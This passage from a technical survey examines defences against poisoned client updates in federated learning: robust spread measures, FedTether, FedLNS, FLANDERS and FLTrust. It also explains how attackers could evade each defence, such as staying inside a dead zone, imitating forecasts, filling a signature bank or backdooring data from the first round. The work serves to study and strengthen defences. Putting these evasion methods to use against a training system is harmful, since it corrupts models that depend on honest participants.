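Sₙ = 1.1926 × medianᵢ (medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|)

For Sₙ, the server finds the median distance from each client's score to the others, takes the median of those medians, and multiplies it by a constant. For Qₙ, it sorts the distances between all pairs of scores, takes the one about a quarter of the way up the list, and multiplies it by 2.219. The two constants make the results match the standard deviation for large normal samples.

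Both measures have a breakdown point of 50%, and comparing every pair of scores takes almost no time because each model has only one score. The next table compares them with the MAD when the server keeps the median as its centre and allows two units of spread on each side. The false-flag column uses the log-normal scores from above. The last two columns use normal honest scores and the worst case for each measure, with the attackers' scores far away on one side. All figures are for very large rounds.

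| Measure | Efficiency on normal data | Log-normal false flags | Upper limit, 20% attackers | Upper limit, 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled MAD | 37% | 8.8% | 3.1 SDs | 6.7 SDs |
| Sₙ | 58% | 8.8% | 3.3 SDs | 6.6 SDs |
| Qₙ | 82% | 9.1% | 3.5 SDs | 7.4 SDs |

Neither measure reduces the false flags caused by skew, because the outlier rule still extends the same distance above and below the median and so flags honest models in a long upper tail. NIST describes Sₙ as appropriate for asymmetric distributions because it does not measure distances from a centre, but this advantage applies only to estimating the spread.

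Ties can also reduce both measures to zero. If six of ten scores are equal, each of those six clients has a median distance of zero, so Sₙ is zero. The six equal scores also form 15 pairs with a distance of zero, and with ten clients Qₙ is based on the 15th smallest distance, so it is zero too. A server that uses either measure still needs to set a minimum spread.

The real advantage of Sₙ and Qₙ is a steadier band, but that advantage is smaller in rounds with few models. Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample Rousseeuw-Croux scale estimators*, found that both measures are noticeably less efficient in small samples than the figures of 58% and 82% suggest. Qₙ also needs its own correction for sample size, whereas Sₙ is almost unbiased with ten values.

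Park and colleagues also studied the Shamos estimator, which is based on the median distance between all pairs. Its efficiency is 67% with ten normally distributed values, compared with 47% for the MAD, but it can withstand only two bad scores in ten. Sₙ is the better choice for a server that may face three or four attackers in a round of ten. The server should apply Sₙ to the logarithms of the scores if the scores are strongly skewed.

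## What the server does with a flag, and what to compare with when attackers may be the majority

The server's simplest option is to leave a flagged model out of that round's average. It can also keep the model but give it less weight. Neither helps if the server flags the wrong clients, which can happen once attackers make up half of the clients in the round. The server then has to compare the models with something from outside the round.

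### Excluding a model or reducing its weight

Exclusion gives every model a weight of one or zero, so a tiny change in a score can determine whether a model counts. In the running example with two attackers, the upper limit is 1.74. If the client at 1.4 scored 1.73, its model would count fully, and at 1.75 it would not count at all. The limit also depends on the other clients' scores. If the client scored 1.6, the server would exclude it in a round without attackers, where the limit is 1.52, but accept it in the round with two attackers.

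*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) reduces weights instead. Each client has a reputation rᵢ, which multiplies its usual weight:

new w = w + (r₁n₁u₁ + … + rₘnₘuₘ) / (r₁n₁ + … + rₘnₘ)

An honest client with rare data then keeps some influence even when the server flags it, but so does an attacker. Suppose two of ten clients with equal amounts of data are attackers with reputations of 0.1, and the others have reputations of 1. The attackers' combined weight falls from 20% to 2.4%, but if they submit updates a hundred times the median length, they can still move the average by 2.4 times the median length. So the framework also shortens any update longer than twice the median length, which means these two attackers can move the average by at most about 5% of the median length.

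Excluding a correctly flagged model needs no such cap. Reducing weights makes more sense when many flags are wrong, as they often are on uneven data. Shrestha and Joshi's tests support this slightly, since weighting alone beat weighting plus rejection by about one percentage point on their most uneven data.

### FedTether's dead zone

Al-Masri's FedTether, published in November 2026, leaves most weights alone and reduces the rest steeply. In each round, the server works through these steps:

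1. It computes the coordinate-wise median of the updates, m.
2. It scores each update by its squared distance from that median, dᵢ = ‖uᵢ − m‖².
3. It sets the spread, s, to the scaled MAD of the scores or half their median, whichever is larger.
4. It converts each score to zᵢ = (dᵢ − median of d) / s.
5. It multiplies each client's usual weight by exp(−2 × max(0, zᵢ − 3)) and averages the updates with the new weights.

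Scores up to 3 fall in a "dead zone" and carry no penalty. If every score falls in it, the result is exactly the same as plain averaging.

| zᵢ | Weight under exclusion at 3 | Weight under FedTether |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0003 |

This is still close to a cutoff, but the weight doesn't drop suddenly at 3. An attacker gains nothing by going past 3, because the weight falls faster than the distance grows. An attacker at exactly 3 keeps full weight, just as under exclusion.

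The minimum spread in step 3 can be larger than the scaled MAD, in which case it sets the width of the dead zone. If the scores in the running example were squared distances, the scaled MAD would be 0.297 and the minimum spread, half the median, would be 0.575. The dead zone would then end at 2.88 instead of 2.04, but the attackers would still lose over 99.9% of their weight.

Because of this minimum, FedTether penalizes an update only if its squared distance is more than 2.5 times the median. In the earlier model with 10,000 independent parameters, honest squared distances are about 10,000, with an SD of about 141, but the dead zone extends to 25,000. An attacker could take an ordinary update, shift it by 120 honest SDs in one direction, and keep full weight. No honest client in that model would come anywhere near such a shift, which weakens Al-Masri's argument that an update inside the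 dead zone can do no more harm than an unusual honest one. The argument is more plausible when the data are very uneven, because honest distances then vary far more.

Al-Masri tested FedTether on CIFAR-10 with ten clients with uneven data. The table gives the final accuracy with three attackers, averaged over five runs. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. This reduces the influence of clients whose updates are far from the rest in every round.

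| Method | Large noise | Reversed updates | Subtle changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.094 | 0.551 | 0.681 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.713 | 0.469 | 0.492 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.387 |
| RFA | 0.726 | 0.602 | 0.609 |
| FedTether | 0.724 | 0.600 | 0.685 |

FedTether is at or near the top of every column. With four attackers making subtle changes, it reached 0.566, compared with 0.318 for the median and 0.148 for Multi-Krum, even though Multi-Krum received the true number of attackers.

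FedTether roughly matched plain averaging, as it had with three attackers, so those large gaps are not evidence that it detected the subtle attackers. The other methods did worse because they discarded or underused honest updates that differed for innocent reasons, a loss that Al-Masri calls the "robustness tax". The same thing happened in a test with 50 clients, 15 of them attackers, where 20 clients took part in each round. Plain averaging reached 0.612, FedTether 0.601 and Multi-Krum 0.225. Plain averaging did better than a poor defence, but it did nothing to stop the attackers.

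The tests also don't establish that reducing weights is better than excluding models. Large noise should push an attacker's weight almost to zero, while subtle changes leave it near one, so a hard cutoff at 3 would probably have given similar results in both cases. Reversed updates may fall in between. If FedTether had removed all three attackers in the reversal test, the same seven honest clients would have remained as in the noise test, and accuracy should have been closer to 0.724 than to 0.600, so some reversed updates probably kept part of their weight.

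None of the attackers coordinated, saw other clients' updates or adapted to the defence.

### Why a single round is not enough at one half

Davies and Gather's example of two equal groups of numbers applies here too. When attackers make up half of the participants in a round, the scores don't show which half is honest. A rule that uses only the scores therefore makes the same choice whichever half is honest, and is wrong in one of the two cases. Attackers who make up more than half can create the same even split by having the extra ones behave honestly.

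*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) gives a short proof for two clients, one of them an attacker. It applies to any deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same result for the same submissions:

1. Suppose the rule guarantees a result within a distance t of the honest client's best value.
2. Let the two clients' submissions point to best values x₁ and x₂ that are more than 2t apart.
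3. If client 1 is honest, the result must lie within t of x₁. If client 2 is honest, it must lie within t of x₂.
4. The server receives the same submissions either way, so it returns the same result, which cannot be within t of both values.

Neither randomizing the rule nor giving each client more training data solves the problem. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) considers two equal camps with targets of −1 and +1. Suppose a randomized rule comes within ½ of the honest camp's target with a probability of at least two thirds, whichever camp is honest. Its output would then have to be within ½ of both −1 and +1 at least a third of the time, which is impossible.

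These proofs rule out a guarantee, but a server can still succeed in some cases. If six of ten clients each send different random noise and the other four submit similar models, a server could reasonably guess that the four are honest. But attackers who know this will submit models that resemble one another.

A score can also use outside information. If the score is accuracy on test images, for example, low values are bad. But the MAD rule still computes its centre and spread from the current round's scores. If most clients are attackers whose models have poor accuracy, the median is poor too, and a rule that flags only unusually low scores accepts them. To withstand a majority of attackers, the server therefore needs a cutoff from outside the round as well as a suitable score.

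Defences that don't use the MAD have the same difficulty. *MUDGUARD* (2022) warns that models trained with two of them, FLAME and EIFFeL, could be no better than random guessing when at least half the clients are malicious.

### A bank of past signatures

Li and colleagues' FedLNS, from August 2026, still uses the median and MAD but computes them over many more clients than take part in one round. Its steps are:

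1. The server records how each client in the round changed the model's normalization parameters. This is the client's signature, and it replaces that client's previous entry in a bank.
2. For each parameter, the server computes the median and raw MAD over the whole bank, with a small minimum for the MAD.
3. It expresses each current client's changes as distances from the bank's medians in raw MADs. The median size of these distances is the client's deviation.
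4. It tests whether the round's clients are better described as one group or two. If there is one group, it keeps everyone. If there are two, it keeps the group with the lower median deviation.

The tests had 200 clients, 80 of them attackers in the hardest setting, and drew 20 for each round. In that setting, at least ten of the 20 are attackers in about 23% of rounds, so a rule that used only that round's models would often lack an honest majority. The bank is much more likely to have one. Li and colleagues started screening once it held 100 clients, which takes about seven rounds, and left the model unchanged until then. The chance that attackers make up at least half of 100 randomly drawn clients is only about 0.3%, though the paper's general formula guarantees only that it is below about 13%. Once all 200 clients are in the bank, the attackers' share is exactly 40%.

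The next table gives the perplexity of the resulting language models with 40% attackers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. In each case, the comparison is with the best of six other methods.

| Model and data | FedLNS, even data | Best other method | FedLNS, uneven data | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | 1,282 | 1,450 | 1,287 | 1,580 |
| BERT-style, Tiny Shakespeare | 698 | 726 | 658 | 732 |
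| LLaMA-style, StackOverflow | 217 | 229 | 220 | 233 |

For the GPT-style model on even data, raising the attacker share from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 2.8% under FedLNS and 28% under plain averaging. These were very weak language models, though. A perplexity of 1,282 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,282 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). The attack was also crude, since every attacker substituted random tokens for all the tokens its model was supposed to predict.

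A fuller bank gave better results early in training. Waiting until the bank held 150 clients, rather than screening from the start, reduced perplexity over the first ten rounds of screening by 11% for the GPT-style model and 75% for the LLaMA-style one. No test removed the bank altogether, so it is unknown how much the bank contributed relative to the choice of parameters and the clustering.

With FedLNS, attackers must make up less than half of the whole population, rather than less than half of each round. Li and colleagues assume that a fixed minority of clients is malicious, clients keep the same identity, and attackers don't imitate honest signatures. An attacker who can register many new accounts could fill the bank, because the server stores every signature, including those of clients it then excludes. Stored signatures also go out of date. With one client in ten taking part in each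 round, they are about nine rounds old on average, and honest signatures may have changed since.

### Forecasting each client's next model

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, compare each client with a forecast instead of with the other clients. They expect honest training to follow a regular path and malicious models to depart from it. Their system, FLANDERS, works as follows:

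1. The server arranges the round's models in a table, Θₜ, with one column per client and one row per parameter. To save computation, it uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters.
2. From recent rounds, it finds the two matrices A and B that best predict each table from the one before it, so that Θₜ ≈ AΘₜ₋₁B.
3. It forecasts the current table and scores each client by the squared distance between its model and its forecast.
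4. It keeps the k models with the lowest scores and discards the rest.
5. Before the next forecast, it replaces the discarded models in its records with earlier models from the same clients or with the global model.

In tests where 80 of 100 clients were attackers and every client took part in every round, FLANDERS removed all the attackers and no honest clients in all 16 combinations of four attacks and four image benchmarks. When the server averaged the remaining models, accuracy on handwritten digits was 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 without the filter.

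This success seems to depend partly on knowing how many attackers there are. Precision (the share of removed models that were malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious models removed) in every reported result. When at least one attacker is caught, the two are equal only if the server removes exactly as many models as there are attackers, so k was apparently set to the true number of honest clients. If the server had kept 50 models instead of 20, at least 30 of them would have been malicious. A MAD cutoff on the forecast errors could not replace this knowledge, because with 80% attackers the median error is likely to be an attacker's.

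FLANDERS did worse in some tests with fewer attackers. When 20% of clients were malicious, it was perfect in 13 of the 16 combinations. But on handwritten digits, against an attack that optimizes its updates to do the most damage, only 13% of the models it removed were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. The attackers' models were evidently more predictable than the honest ones, perhaps because a small group has to stay closer to the honest clients to get past a defence.

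Attackers can also make themselves predictable on purpose. In another test, five of 20 clients ran the server's forecasting method and submitted its predictions as their models. When they knew which parameters the server checked, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.10 with the filter and 0.25 without it, because the server kept the attackers' models and discarded honest ones. Gabrielli and colleagues consider it unrealistic for attackers to know this. When the attackers had to guess the parameters, the filter made little difference with plain averaging (accuracy was 0.43 with it and 0.45 without).

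The forecasts also depend on a first round without attackers. If attackers take part in that round, the server has no history to catch them with, and their models enter the records used for the next forecast. The paper suggests using an established robust rule for the first round, but those rules need an honest majority, which this setting lacks. In the paper's plot of accuracy over time with 80% attackers, the attack begins only in round 3.

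In the later *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, the same researchers found that 100 parameters were enough to catch every attacker when 80% of clients were attackers. They recommend FLANDERS for tens to hundreds of clients. In a network of millions of phones, few clients take part in consecutive rounds, so the server has no forecast for most of them and instead uses their models' distance from the global model. The researchers have not yet extended FLANDERS to backdoors, and an attacker who trains steadily on backdoored data from the first round might look as regular as an honest client.

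### Trusted data held by the server

A server with its own data can judge each client without reference to the others. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small, clean training set and train on it in every round, as a client would. Call the resulting update u₀. The server then combines the clients' updates in three steps:

1. It gives each client a trust score, Tᵢ = max(0, cosine of uᵢ and u₀).
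2. It rescales every update to the length of u₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

An update that points away from u₀ gets no weight, and rescaling prevents attackers from making up for low trust with a large update. The trust scores do not depend on how many attackers there are. If four honest clients have cosines of 0.6 and six attackers have cosines of 0.1, the attackers are 60% of the clients but get only 0.6 / (2.4 + 0.6), or 20%, of the total weight.

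Cao and colleagues found that fewer than 100 trusted examples were enough for FLTrust. When 60% of clients colluded in an attack designed against it, its error rate on handwritten digits was 4%, the same as for plain averaging with no attack. By comparison, an attack on Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

FLTrust needs trusted data that is not too different from the clients' data overall. An honest hospital whose patients differ greatly from those in the trusted data may produce an update at right angles to u₀ and receive no weight, so clients with rare data are again at risk. A backdoored update that mostly reflects the normal task can receive a high weight because its direction will be close to u₀, like the small hidden change in the earlier toy example, whose cosine was 0.995.

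*FedReason* (2026) shows the difference between a reference from the round and one from outside it. Its system uses a large language model to decide how to combine the updates. Three of the ten clients were attackers that sent reversed updates. One statistic compared each update's direction with the mean of the other nine, but the attackers' updates were so large that they dominated every mean, and the statistic flagged all seven honest clients. The system still excluded all three attackers from the first round and did not exclude any honest clients. In tests on a separate dataset, the models of three malicious clients had accuracies of 5.6%, 7.6% and 13.4%, while an honest client with skewed data reached 37.6%. A fixed cutoff of 25% would have separated the malicious clients from the honest one, whatever the number of attackers, but someone would have had to choose it without knowing these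 results.

SURA also gets both its reference and its threshold from outside the round, using ten labelled images for the reference and honest development runs to set the cutoff. *FedGuard* (2025) also relies on trusted data, but aims to need much less of it than methods like FLTrust and to cope with very uneven client data and attacks that change from round to round.

Even a small trusted set can be hard to obtain. Al-Masri assumes that a server for household devices and sensors has no such set, and Gabrielli and colleagues object that FLTrust changes the usual arrangement by making the server act as a client. A group of hospitals could probably agree on 100 shared examples more easily than a phone company could collect messages that represent all its users. The hospitals would still have to decide whose patients the examples should represent.
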